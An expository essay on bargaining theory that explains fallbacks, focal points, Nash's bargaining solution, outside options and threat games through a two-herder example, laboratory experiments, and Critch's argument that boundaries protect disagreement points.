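# Fallbacks, Focal Points and Retreat: Whether Stable Boundaries Form Between Bargaining Parties

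## The claim and the terms it uses

In the theory of bargaining, a boundary is a line, physical or social, that separates what one party controls from what another controls. Examples include frontiers, garden fences, and an understanding between two trade unions about which jobs belong to whose members. One conjecture is that bargaining itself tends to produce such lines. On this view, two opponents who could keep pushing at each other instead settle at a line and stay there, because each has something safe to withdraw behind and neither expects the other to stop anywhere else.

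The conjecture has two sources. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined an army retreating through territory crossed by a river. He argued that the river is the only line where the army can stop without its enemy expecting it to retreat further. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) started from the mathematics of bargaining, in which theorists usually take as given what each side will have if the talks collapse. He argued that this assumption makes sense only if the negotiators have a safe place to go back to, such as a home.

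Schelling's river runs through the ground the armies contest and marks where their bargaining ends, while Critch's front door has to be in place before bargaining starts. The two ideas combine easily in a quarrel over a meadow between two walled farms, because the walls give each farmer a safe place to retreat to and a ditch across the meadow gives them a place to stop. They are harder to combine when the walls themselves are in dispute. Critch remarks that in wars between states, almost the whole interaction concerns a boundary that somebody has violated or threatens to violate, and the new boundaries that may follow.

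### Four claims in one

The conjecture contains four claims, and any one of them could be true while another is false.

1. Fallbacks limit where a line can lie. A fallback is what one party gets if bargaining fails, and a party that understands its position will not accept a line that leaves it with less.
2. A boundary protects the fallbacks. Where one party can reach into the other's home ground and make refusal more painful, the value of refusing depends on what happens in the talks, and it no longer sets a fixed limit.
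3. Among the lines that remain possible, the parties settle on one that stands out. An outcome that parties expect each other to choose because it stands out is a focal point.
4. The line then holds, because crossing it changes what each side expects next. An army that gives up the river has shown its enemy no other place where it can be counted on to stand.

Cases with some of these features but not others are easy to find. The buyer and seller of a house have clear limits but often no prominent price between them. Schelling's armies have no safe home in his example, and his argument about the river still works, so the claim about prominence does not depend on the claim about protection. Neighbours may agree on a stream as their border because it is prominent, then fight over it ten years later, when one of them has grown much stronger and expectations no longer keep the border stable.

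The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Finding the limits is mostly arithmetic if one accepts the assumptions of bargaining theory. Researchers have tested prominence in focal-point experiments since Schelling's own informal ones. It is harder to test in a laboratory whether a line lasts, so much of the evidence has to come from history and from models of long dealings between the same parties. One claim could also fail without refuting the whole conjecture. If only the claim about protection were false, stable lines could still form, though threats might have decided where.

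### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, judged by that party's own preferences. If a house is worth $200,000 to a buyer and she gets it for $170,000, her payoff is $30,000. Critch points out that, under the standard axioms, one can multiply all of a person's payoffs by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, and still describe the same preferences. Preferences therefore don't determine which outcome is worth zero, so bargaining theorists have to choose the zero point on some other basis.

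A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of one strategy for each player, where each strategy gives its player the highest expected payoff if the others do as predicted. In his example, two people must each decide, at the same moment, whether to be friendly or aggressive toward the other. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

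| | Second player friendly | Second player aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| First player friendly | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| First player aggressive | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the second player is friendly, the first does best by being friendly too, getting 50 instead of 40. If the second is aggressive, the first does best by being aggressive, getting 20 instead of 0. The same is true for the second player, so the game has one equilibrium in which both are friendly and another in which both are aggressive.

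Myerson also explains why theorists look for equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting otherwise, so the prediction would fail because people believed it. Rational players could therefore all share only a prediction that is an equilibrium, which leaves one candidate when a game has a single equilibrium but gives no way to choose when it has several.

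Myerson uses an example of two islands to show that sensible people may not end up in the equilibrium that is better for everyone. On both islands, people meet in pairs every day and play the game in the table. People on one island have come to expect friendliness, and people on the other have come to expect aggression. The two groups are equally rational and face identical payoffs. But a person on the aggressive island can't improve matters alone, because behaving as people do on the friendly island lowers her own payoff from 20 to 0.

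In any case, the reply does not help when the parties are dividing something, because an equilibrium that is better for one side is then worse for the other. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people each write down a claim to part of $100, without communicating. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each gets what he claimed, and otherwise neither gets anything. If one claims $70, the other's best reply is $30, since a smaller claim wastes money and a larger one leaves both with nothing. And $70 is the best reply to $30, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same is true of every pair of whole-dollar claims that adds up to exactly $100, such as $50 and $50 or $99 and $1, so the game has 101 such equilibria. Repeated play does not narrow the choice, since the "folk theorems" of game theory, which Critch cites, show that repeated dealings and the power to make commitments tend to produce very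 large sets of equilibria.

In work published in 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling had already objected to the project in 1960, because any theorist could regard his own rule as self-enforcing, provided that everyone had accepted it. If so, the payoffs alone cannot settle which equilibrium people will expect, and something else has to bring their expectations together. The claim is that prominence does this.

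### What each side has if talks fail

The formal theory of bargaining goes back to 1950, when the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* treated a bargain as a two-person game in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Suppose the owner of a house would rather keep it than sell for less than $150,000. If the talks fail, the owner's fallback is to keep the house and the buyer's is to keep her money. Negotiation manuals call a fallback the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the two fallbacks yield. Theorists use it as the zero point, measuring each side's gain from a deal by how far the deal improves on that side's fallback.

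The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both parties prefer to their fallbacks. In the house example, it runs from $150,000 to $200,000. Scholars of war use the same idea. Powell (2006) adopts a definition from his fellow political scientist James Fearon, in which the range consists of the settlements that states prefer to the gamble of conflict.

The claim about limits can be correct and still leave open where inside the limits a line will fall. The buyer would pay $190,000 rather than lose the house, and if the owner knows this, she has no obvious reason to accept $170,000. But the owner would take $160,000 rather than lose the sale, and the buyer may know that too. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that "there is no resting place" in such a range, because every point in it is one from which at least one party would have retreated, and the other party knows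 this.

A party's fallback can differ from its no-interaction baseline, which is what the party would have if the other did not exist. In the house example the two are the same, because a buyer who walks away is where she would have been had she never met the owner. They differ when one side can harm the other. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 100 a week until a racketeer moves into the street. If she refuses to pay him, he breaks her windows and her earnings fall to 60. Her no-interaction baseline is 100 and her fallback is 60. If she pays him 30 and keeps 70, she is better off than if she had refused, but worse off than if he had never come.

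Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds this gap into a model of bargaining between humanity and AI systems. He writes *b* for the human payoff before AI and δ for the fraction of it that humans would lose if bargaining failed, so that the human fallback is

*d* = (1 − δ) × *b*.

For the shopkeeper, δ is 0.4. Mohseni argues that bargaining guarantees a party only *d*, so an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides while leaving the weaker one below *b*. This limits how much comfort anyone should take from the conjecture, because the weaker party may have good reason to regret a line that both parties prefer to a breakdown.

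### What "stable" means

A boundary is stable if neither side gains by crossing it, given how the other will respond, and if small shocks do not move it.

A line that passes the first test is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can fail the second test. Myerson's friendly-or-aggressive game has a third equilibrium, in which each player acts at random and is friendly with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, friendliness yields an average of 50 × 2/3, or about 33.3, and aggression yields the same amount, 40 × 2/3 plus 20 × 1/3, so neither player gains by changing. But if one player comes to think the other is friendly with probability slightly above 2/3, friendliness becomes strictly better, and if the estimate falls slightly below 2/3, aggression does. Any disturbance therefore moves the pair toward one of the other two equilibria, where both are friendly or both are aggressive. Those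 two can withstand considerable disturbance. Two friendly players, for example, stay friendly as long as each thinks the other is friendly with probability above 2/3. The aggressive equilibrium is stable in the same way even though it is bad for both players, so stability does not show that an outcome is good.

For borders, the second test is harder to pass. Myerson describes a state that reacts fiercely to a tiny violation of its frontier because it fears that a mild response would lead others to expect it to surrender much more territory without a fight. The expectations that keep neighbours behind the line therefore also make a trivial crossing serious. He adds that if neighbours disagree even slightly about where the line is, one side's defence looks like an attack to the other. Presumably, a line survives small shocks only if both parties agree closely on where it runs and can tell an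 accidental crossing from a deliberate probe.

### Two herders and a strip of fields

For example, two herders share a row of 100 equally good fields, one starting from the west end and the other from the east. Each herder values a field at 1. If the western herder has the first *k* fields and the eastern herder has the rest, their payoffs are *k* and 100 − *k*, so when the line between them moves by one field, one herder gains exactly what the other loses.

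If they cannot agree, they can fight, and the winner takes the whole strip of 100 fields. Each has an even chance of winning, and each gives up the equivalent of 10 fields in value by fighting, whoever wins. Both know these numbers, and both value a gamble at its average payoff.

Either herder would graze the whole strip if alone on it, so each has a no-interaction baseline of 100, and no line can give that to both. They share an interest in avoiding the losses from a fight, like the two commanders in another of Schelling's puzzles, who must each order troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and Schelling assumes they also clash if the lines leave an appreciable gap.

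The strip is deliberately simple. Its numbers are enough to work out how tightly the fallbacks limit where the line can fall, but all the fields look alike, neither herder has a wall to withdraw behind, and the two are and remain equally strong. A stream across the strip after field 60 would give the herders a prominent place to stop, one that would favour the herder in the west.

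## How a fallback limits where a line can lie

Before the herders discuss any line, each can work out what refusing it would be worth. A fight gives him the whole strip half of the time and costs him the value of 10 fields either way, so on average it yields

½ × 100 − 10 = 40.

Any line that gives the western herder more than 40 fields is therefore better for him than fighting. The eastern herder also needs more than 40, which leaves fewer than 60 for the western herder. Both gain by not fighting if the line falls between these limits. If it falls exactly after field 40 or field 60, one of them gets only what he would expect from a fight, so he has no reason to prefer the line to fighting or fighting to the line.

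The range is 20 fields wide because the strip is worth 100 and the herders' fallbacks add up to 80, so an agreement saves 20 for them to divide. If each stood to lose 25 in a fight, each would expect to end up with 25, and both could accept any line between 25 and 75. If they lost nothing by fighting, each would expect 50, and both could accept only a line in the middle. The more destructive a fight would be, the more lines the herders could agree on, and the harder it is to predict which they will choose.

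These calculations assume that the herders agree on the odds. If each instead believes he would win with probability 0.65, each expects 55 from a fight. No line can give both of them 55 fields, so the range is empty, even though the losses from fighting are unchanged. Caution widens the range. A herder who fights and loses has no fields and is 10 worse off for having fought. If he would accept as few as 35 fields to avoid that risk, his limit is 35, and if his neighbour is equally cautious, the range stretches from 35 to 65.

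A negotiator also has to notice when the range is empty. To screen language models for *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had them negotiate the purchase of a site when no possible deal would leave both sides better off than walking away. A model had to walk away reliably to enter the main tests.

As in the house sale, this arithmetic sets a range but does not determine a point inside it. If a stream crossed the strip after field 65, the eastern herder would get 35 by stopping there, and he would rather fight, however prominent the stream was. If it ran after field 55, both herders would rather stop there than fight, but they would also accept a line at 45 or 52. The stream after field 60 is a marginal case because it leaves the eastern herder with exactly 40, so any further grievance, even a small one, could lead him to fight.

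### Nash's rule for choosing one point

Nash nevertheless argued that rational bargainers should arrive at one particular agreement. He assumed that each knows the other's preferences and that the two are equally skilled. He also let them agree on lotteries, such as tossing a coin between two bargains, so that any average of two possible bargains is itself possible. He then asked what conditions a reasonable solution should meet. In words, they are:

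- The parties do not settle on a bargain if another one would be better for both.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- If the parties would choose a certain bargain from a large set, they would still choose it after some of the other bargains became unavailable.
- The choice does not depend on the units in which anyone measures a party's payoffs. (Nash builds this condition into his account of preferences instead of listing it with the others.)

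Only one rule meets all four. For every bargain that leaves both parties at or above their fallbacks, take each party's gain over its fallback, multiply the two gains, and choose the bargain with the largest product. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the payoffs from a bargain and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the fallbacks, the parties choose the bargain that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

To prove this, Nash chooses units so that the bargain with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could use a lottery to mix a little of it into the bargain where both gain 1, and the mixture would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. Nash then imagines a larger, symmetrical set of bargains that contains all the real ones and in which the gains never add up to more than 2. In that set,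 the first two conditions leave only the bargain where both gain 1. By the third condition, the parties must still choose it when only the real bargains are available.

For the herders, a line after field *k* gives gains of *k* − 40 and 60 − *k*. The product of these gains is 5 × 15 = 75 at field 45 and 18 × 2 = 36 at field 58, and its maximum is 100, at field 50. The rule splits the gain equally whenever each party values each extra unit as much as the last, as the herders do with fields. Nash makes this point about money, and in the house sale the rule gives a price of $175,000.

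In Nash's own example, which involves no money, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the rule, Bill gives up everything except the box, and Jack everything except the hat. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60.

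Bill hands over the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. The sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Nash's fourth condition explains why the sum is a poor guide. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 3 would describe the same preferences. But the ball would then count as 3 for Jack, so the sum would be higher if he had it. Every product would triple, so the bargains would still rank in the same order by product.

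The rule also predicts how far the line moves when a fallback changes. Suppose the harm to the eastern herder from a fight were 30 instead of 10, perhaps because his animals are less able to stand it. His fallback drops from 40 to 20, the range now runs from 40 to 80, and the product is largest at field 60, where each gains 20. He gets 10 fewer fields in the agreement because his fallback fell by 20. Each herder could therefore gain by making refusal worse for the other, for example by threats.

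Other rules can be defended too. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to exactly one solution. They replaced Nash's third condition with a requirement that, roughly, new possibilities in a party's favour never leave that party worse off. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had without pushing the other below its fallback.

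The two rules agree on the herders' strip, where each herder could gain at most 20 and a line at 50 gives each of them half of that. They disagree if a cliff prevents the herders from drawing a line east of field 52. Nash's rule still gives 50, because the cliff only rules out lines the herders would not have chosen. But the western herder can now gain at most 12, while his neighbour can still gain 20, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule moves the line to 47.5. The western herder then gains 7.5 out of 12 and the eastern herder 12.5 out of 20, which is 62.5 percent in each case.

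Two herders who agree completely about their fallbacks could therefore still disagree about the line, because one thinks the lost possibilities should count and the other does not. They also need a shared rule, which the fallbacks cannot supply. This problem is not visible on the plain strip, where both rules give 50. A simple idea of fairness or a habit of looking for the middle would also give 50, so we could not tell from a line at 50 which of these had produced it.

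### Leaving for good and holding out

Bargaining can fail because the talks drag on without a result or because one party leaves for good. A striking worker may earn a little from odd jobs and also have an offer of a permanent job at another firm. She can keep bargaining while she does odd jobs, but she has to give up on her old employer to take the permanent job. The odd-job money is a payoff she receives during deadlock, and the permanent job is an outside option.

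Either amount might seem the right fallback for her in Nash's rule. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models the talks move by move to work out when the rule is the right one to use. In both of its models the parties take turns making offers. They are pushed to agree by impatience in one model and by the risk that the talks will break down in the other. Each model has only one equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat she would not carry out. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

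The model with impatience shows why the outside option is special. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100, and every refusal causes a delay that makes whatever they later agree on worth 10 percent less. Let *x* be the amount that the person making an offer can keep. Whoever receives the offer could refuse it and make the next one, which would bring *x* after a delay, worth 0.9*x* now. The first person therefore has to offer 0.9*x*, and keeps

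*x* = 100 − 0.9*x*, so *x* = 100 ÷ 1.9, or about 52.6.

The other party gets about 47.4. If each delay lowers the value of a deal by only 1 percent, the shares are about 50.25 and 49.75, and they approach 50 each as the delays become shorter.

If Ann can also leave for good with 30, the outcome doesn't change. Ben still offers her 47.4 and ignores any threat to leave, because he knows she would be giving up 47.4 to get 30. If the option is worth 60, Ann really would leave rather than take 47.4, so Ben has to offer her 60. He doesn't have to offer more, because once she has an offer of 60 she gains nothing by leaving. With very short delays, Ann ends up with 60 and Ben with 40.

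Economists call this the outside-option principle. An option to leave sets a lower limit on what a party gets, and has no effect if the party would get more than that anyway. Splitting the difference, by contrast, gives Ann the value of her option plus half of what remains. The table shows Ann's share of the 100.

| Value of Ann's option | Splitting the difference | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
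| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Splitting the difference is correct if the 30 is a payoff during deadlock, meaning that Ann would collect 30 in total if the talks went on forever, while Ben would collect nothing. Delay then hurts her less than it hurts him, and she benefits from this without leaving the talks. Splitting the difference is also correct if chance may end the talks at any moment and leave Ann with 30 and Ben with nothing. Ann then does not need to threaten to leave, because both know that the talks may end by chance and that this would be worse for Ben.

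The distinction matters for the herders because fighting ends their bargaining for good. Suppose again that a fight would be worth 40 to the western herder and 20 to his neighbour, and that neither can graze the strip while they argue. If a fight begins only when one of them chooses it, the outside-option principle puts the line at 50. The western herder can say that a fight would hurt his neighbour more, but fighting would mean giving up 50 fields for a gamble worth 40, and his neighbour can see that. If the quarrel might turn violent without either of them choosing it, the payoffs from fighting belong in the disagreement point and the line moves to 60. The fallbacks and the range from 40 to 80 are the same in both cases.

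The herders might also keep grazing their animals peacefully on either side of a provisional line while they argue. They would then be using the whole strip during the deadlock, so a formal agreement would not open up any more fields. The line can last without either herder agreeing to it, as long as neither expects to do better by fighting.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two predictions against each other in the laboratory. They considered it naive to treat an outside option as a disagreement payoff, as was usual. They predicted that the option would not affect the final deal unless its holder would otherwise go elsewhere, and they report that this prediction performed well compared with the conventional one. If people generally bargain this way, a weak alternative does not move a line, and two parties who would both do badly by walking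 out could settle on many different lines.

### What people do with an alternative

A larger experiment gave the theory less support. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end, the second player's outside option and who moved first, among other things. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and outcomes were often inefficient. Players with no outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference. By a later calculation, the actual differences were 48 to 88 percent as large as predicted, depending on which demand or payoff is measured.

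That calculation comes from the economists Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich, who have studied the effect of fallbacks more directly. They start from the half-for-one prediction that the herders' example illustrated. If a person's fallback rises by £1, she should get 50p more from the bargain, and if her opponent's rises by £1, she should get 50p less. Every well-known bargaining solution implies this when people divide a fixed sum and value a gamble at its average payoff.

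In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), the subjects knew both fallbacks, which the experimenters drew at random between 5 and 45 percent of the sum. In one version of the game, both people named their demands at the same time, and they got their fallbacks if the demands together exceeded the sum. An extra £1 in a person's own fallback changed the outcome by about 20p, and an extra £1 in the opponent's fallback changed it by slightly less. In the other version, the two could exchange offers freely, and both effects were about 30p. The responses were therefore about 40 percent of the predicted 50p in the first version and 60 percent in the second.

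On the strip, with fallbacks of 40 and 20, splitting the difference moves the line from field 50 to field 60. A 40 percent response would move it only to 54, and a 60 percent response to 56. All of these lines lie well inside the range from 40 to 80, so they are consistent with the limits set by the fallbacks. But the fallbacks affect where the line falls within that range less than the theory predicts.

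Anbarci and Feltovich found the same weak response in early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes did not remove it. They also show that dislike of risk cannot explain it within the standard theory, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can. An equal split may also attract people because it is the obvious proposal, whether or not they care about the other person.

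Making the equal split unattractive is one way to find out how much it matters. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, did this with 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen, who first had to earn their fallbacks. Subjects spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers using a key, earning 15p towards their fallback for each string they finished. Pairs then bargained over £10. One member of each pair usually had shorter strings and could finish more of them, although the instructions did not mention this. Anyone who finished 34 strings had a fallback of £5.10 and would lose money by accepting half. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer was in that position.

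Subjects responded least to their fallbacks when they made simultaneous demands and an equal split was still acceptable to both. They responded more when they had two minutes to exchange offers, but still less than predicted. Under both procedures, they responded more strongly when one of them had a fallback worth more than half of the sum. They responded about as strongly as predicted only when they could exchange offers and one of them had such a fallback.

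Anbarci and Feltovich conclude that people hold on to the equal split partly because it is safe. Someone who has to name a demand without knowing the other party's demand risks losing the deal by asking for more than half, and exchanging offers reduces that risk. The outside-option principle would produce a similar pattern, since an alternative worth less than half would change nothing and one worth more than half would change a lot. The experiment does not show that earning a fallback makes people use it more, because every subject earned one, leaving no group with assigned fallbacks for comparison.

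Older experiments cast doubt on the more basic assumption that people refuse any deal that leaves them below their fallbacks. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment in which Hoffman and Spitzer gave one person in each pair a fallback of around 80 percent of the sum and the other little or nothing. Many pairs still divided the sum equally, so the favoured person gave up a large amount of money. In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer let some subjects win the stronger position in a game of skill, and told some that it was acceptable to take advantage of that position. The permission had more effect than the game, but even with both, the favoured subjects received less on average than they would have got by refusing to agree.

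These subjects bargained face to face, and in the 1982 experiment those who agreed had to sign a record sheet together, so embarrassment may explain much of their generosity. Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects bargained anonymously through computers and kept more of their advantage. Two herders who will be neighbours for years are in some ways more like the subjects who met face to face. The herder with the better fallback might accept a line that gives him less than that fallback if pressing his advantage would shame him in front of a neighbour he meets every morning.

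## What protects a fallback from threats and advance commitments

Each herder gains if refusal becomes more painful for his neighbour, but Nash's 1950 theory did not cover attempts to make it so. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can make threats, where each declares that it intends to harm the other if the other refuses its terms.

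Bargaining in the wider theory has two stages. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and the payoffs from carrying out both declarations become the disagreement point. The parties then bargain from that point. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe a simple version for parties who can pay each other in money or in something that works like money. Such parties choose the joint plan with the largest total payoff and share the gain equally. If *s* is that total, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the payoffs from carrying out the threats, the first party ends up with

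*d*₁ + ½(*s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) = ½*s* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Only the gap between the two fallbacks affects how the parties divide the total. A party can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt itself, as long as it would hurt the other party more.

Suppose each herder has already fenced off the 30 fields nearest his own end, and the 40 fields in the middle lie idle unless the two reach a deal. Each then has a fallback of 30. A deal adds 40, which they share equally, so the line falls after field 50. But suppose also that the western herder could raid his neighbour, ruining 20 of the eastern fields at a cost to himself of 5. If he threatens to do this, the fallbacks become 25 and 10, and he gets

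50 + ½(25 − 10) = 57.5

fields, which leaves 42.5 for his neighbour. No raid takes place, but being able to carry one out is worth 7.5 fields to him. In general, a threat moves the line by half the difference between the harm it would do and what it would cost the threatener. If the raid cost him 25, threatening it would move the line against him, and he would do better to keep quiet.

If the eastern herder can also raid on the same terms, there are four possible disagreement points. Each cell gives the two fallbacks, the western herder's first, and the line that follows from them.

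| | Eastern herder makes no threat | Eastern herder threatens a raid |
|---|---|---|
| Western herder makes no threat | 30 and 30, line at 50 | 10 and 25, line at 42.5 |
| Western herder threatens a raid | 25 and 10, line at 57.5 | 5 and 5, line at 50 |

Each herder gets 7.5 more fields by threatening, whatever his neighbour does. Both therefore threaten, so neither gains an advantage and the line returns to 50. But the range of lines both would accept widens from 30–70 to 5–95, and a breakdown would leave each herder with the equivalent of 5 fields instead of 30. If the talks failed one time in ten, each would average 45.5 fields with mutual threats and 48 without them.

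A fence that stops the raid restores equality even when only one herder can attack. The western herder would spend 5 on a raid that did no damage, so threatening it would lower his share to 47.5. An imperfect fence also works if it reduces the damage to 5 or makes the raid hard enough to cost the raider 20.

This all assumes that a herder would carry out his threat. Once the talks have failed, the western herder would lose 5 by raiding and gain nothing. Schelling considered such threats distinctive because the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, a player who acts alone can expect to get 1 while her opponent gets 5, but she could wreck the game and leave both with nothing. An analysis limited to equilibria leaves out this option because she would lose her 1 by using it. In Nash's threat game, the option makes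 the fallbacks equal, and each player ends up with 3. Which answer is right depends on whether she can bind herself to wreck the game, so protection from threats is closely connected with commitment.

### Critch's argument, step by step

Critch argues that the familiar bargaining solutions need a constant disagreement point, which is what each party has if the talks fail. In practice, what the parties do during the talks can change this. Critch concludes that a fallback means little unless something protects it from the talks, and that boundaries, such as the walls of a home, give that protection.

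Nash's 1950 solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both need a constant disagreement point, but Nash's threat game derives that point from the threats themselves. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes a passage in which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguish two kinds of bargaining. Under fixed threats, the situation alone determines what each party gets without an agreement. Under variable threats, each party can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit itself to one. A boundary in Critch's sense turns bargaining under variable threats into bargaining under fixed threats. Without it, theory can still predict a line, but the line depends partly on who can do more damage.

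To show that talks can change a fallback, Critch gives the example of someone who makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation. The person threatened, who would otherwise have gone home, may go to the police and have the threatener arrested. This lowers the threatener's fallback but not her own. Suppose villagers near the strip would make any raider pay 20. The western herder's threat would then leave him with a fallback of 5 against his neighbour's 10, and the line would move to 47.5. His fallback would depend on how he behaves, which makes his neighbour safer. So Critch asks for slightly more than he needs, since a fallback can vary as long as nobody gains by threatening it.

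To find out which protections exist before the talks begin, Critch proposes three tests and applies them in order:

1. Is there a physical boundary around each party, and is it strong? If so, each can disengage and use its own resources behind it.
2. If not, does a social convention protect the boundary?
3. If there is no convention either, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, that is, before they knew which position each would occupy?

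A strong fence passes the first test for the reasons already given. A convention can be as effective as a fence if people expect others to follow it and to punish those who don't. Respect for ownership may be one such convention. Critch observes that everyday norms, such as minding one's own business and letting people do as they like at home, simplify bargaining elsewhere by giving each person a definite fallback.

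The veil of ignorance is much weaker protection. Suppose two herders know that one of them will be able to raid the other but don't yet know which. If talks always succeed, each averages 50 fields, because he is as likely to get 57.5 as 42.5. A rule of respecting fences also gives him 50, so he has no reason to prefer it. If talks fail one time in ten, he averages 46.75 with raids and 48 without them, so he would vote for the rule. But if he later learns that he is the stronger one, he can gain 7.5 fields by breaking it. The fact that he would have agreed to the rule earlier doesn't give him a reason to forgo those fields, unless he cares about keeping such agreements or expects others to punish him. Critch says only that the parties might already have reached an agreement of this sort, and he labels this part of his essay as research ideas.

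### When the protection is itself a bargain

In a comment on Critch's essay, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the parties may also bargain over what happens when bargaining fails. In the hierarchy he described, the parties first try to reach a deal that respects their boundaries. If they can't, the encounter moves a step away from trade and toward conflict, and they can bargain again from tighter and less comfortable boundaries. If that bargain also fails, the encounter moves another step toward conflict.

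The herders can settle the bargains in this hierarchy from the bottom up. Suppose that only the western herder can raid, and the two have given up on the middle fields. They can still bargain over whether a raid takes place. If they fail, the western herder has 25 fields and the eastern herder has 10. If they agree on peace, they have 60 between them, 25 more than after a raid. Splitting that gain equally leaves the western herder with 37.5 and the eastern herder with 22.5, so the eastern herder has handed over 7.5 fields as tribute. Both know this when they bargain over the middle fields, so they start from 37.5 and 22.5. The middle fields add 20 to each, and the line falls at 57.5.

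That is where the threat of a raid first put it. The extra round of bargaining didn't protect the eastern herder, because it passed the same gap of 15 up to the next level. More levels would not help either if the parties share the gains equally at each one. Some level of the hierarchy must have a fallback that the stronger party can't bargain over, such as a wall he cannot break or a custom he doesn't think of breaking. Nesov guessed that the escalation might continue until the parties can no longer judge how good an outcome is, and he was unsure what would happen after that.

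A party can also be harmed while its boundary holds. A herder upstream can dam the water without touching his neighbour's fence. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, the harm comes from ordinary competition. Two hot-dog sellers must each choose between a beach, where customers want 100 hot dogs a day, and an airport, where they want 40. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally. One seller, here called Ann, earns $1 per hot dog, and the other, Ben, earns $2.

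They earn the most in total if Ann goes to the airport and makes $40 while Ben has the beach to himself and makes $200. An equal split of the $240 would give each of them $120. But if they fail to agree, both will go to the beach, where Ann makes $50 and Ben makes $100. Because Ben's fallback is $50 higher than Ann's, the solution shifts half of that difference, $25, from her to him, which leaves Ann with $95 and Ben with $145. She goes to the airport, and he pays her $55.

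Ann doesn't enter anyone's home or break any norm by selling at the beach. She would also want to go there if the talks failed, since she would make only $40 at the airport, so Schelling would count her warning as only a statement of her incentives. But her presence on the beach lowers Ben's fallback from $200 to $100. Protecting what each has at home does not settle how much of the beach Ben is entitled to, and neither can use the beach as if the other didn't exist unless the other stays away.

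### Rules that count threats and rules that discount them

Kalai and Kalai's coco ("cooperative-competitive") value gives each party half of the largest total payoff they can reach together. It then adds to the stronger party's share, and subtracts from the weaker's, half of the payoff gap that the stronger can guarantee when each tries to outdo the other. For two parties who can pay each other and both know all the payoffs, it matches the result of Nash's threat game and of several other solutions that let the parties choose their threats. Kalai and Kalai offer it mainly as a guide for arbitrators and don't claim that people bargain this way. One of their axioms is that taking an option away from a player never raises her payoff, so an arbitrator who accepts it can't make a player worse off for having the means to do harm.

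The requirement that the parties can pay each other is stricter than it sounds. In a comment on Critch's essay, the AI researcher John Wentworth explained that the amounts have to be small enough for each extra unit of money to be worth about the same as the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, also an AI researcher, replied that the stakes are too large for that in the games that matter most. Wentworth suspected that a weaker condition would be enough, but he had not worked it out. The herders meet the strict condition only because the example gives every field a value of 1, including the last field that keeps a herder from starving.

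Some writers want a rule that rewards threats less. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous Diffractor treats the coco value as a contest in which both players choose what to do if they can't agree. Diffractor looks for "kinder fallback points" to replace the ones this contest produces, and presents the problem as open. The ROSE value, a proposal from the same discussions, goes further, because its payoffs stay the same when players receive buttons that destroy value, however powerful the buttons are and whoever holds them. A raid works roughly like such a button, so a rule of this kind would keep the herders' line at 50.

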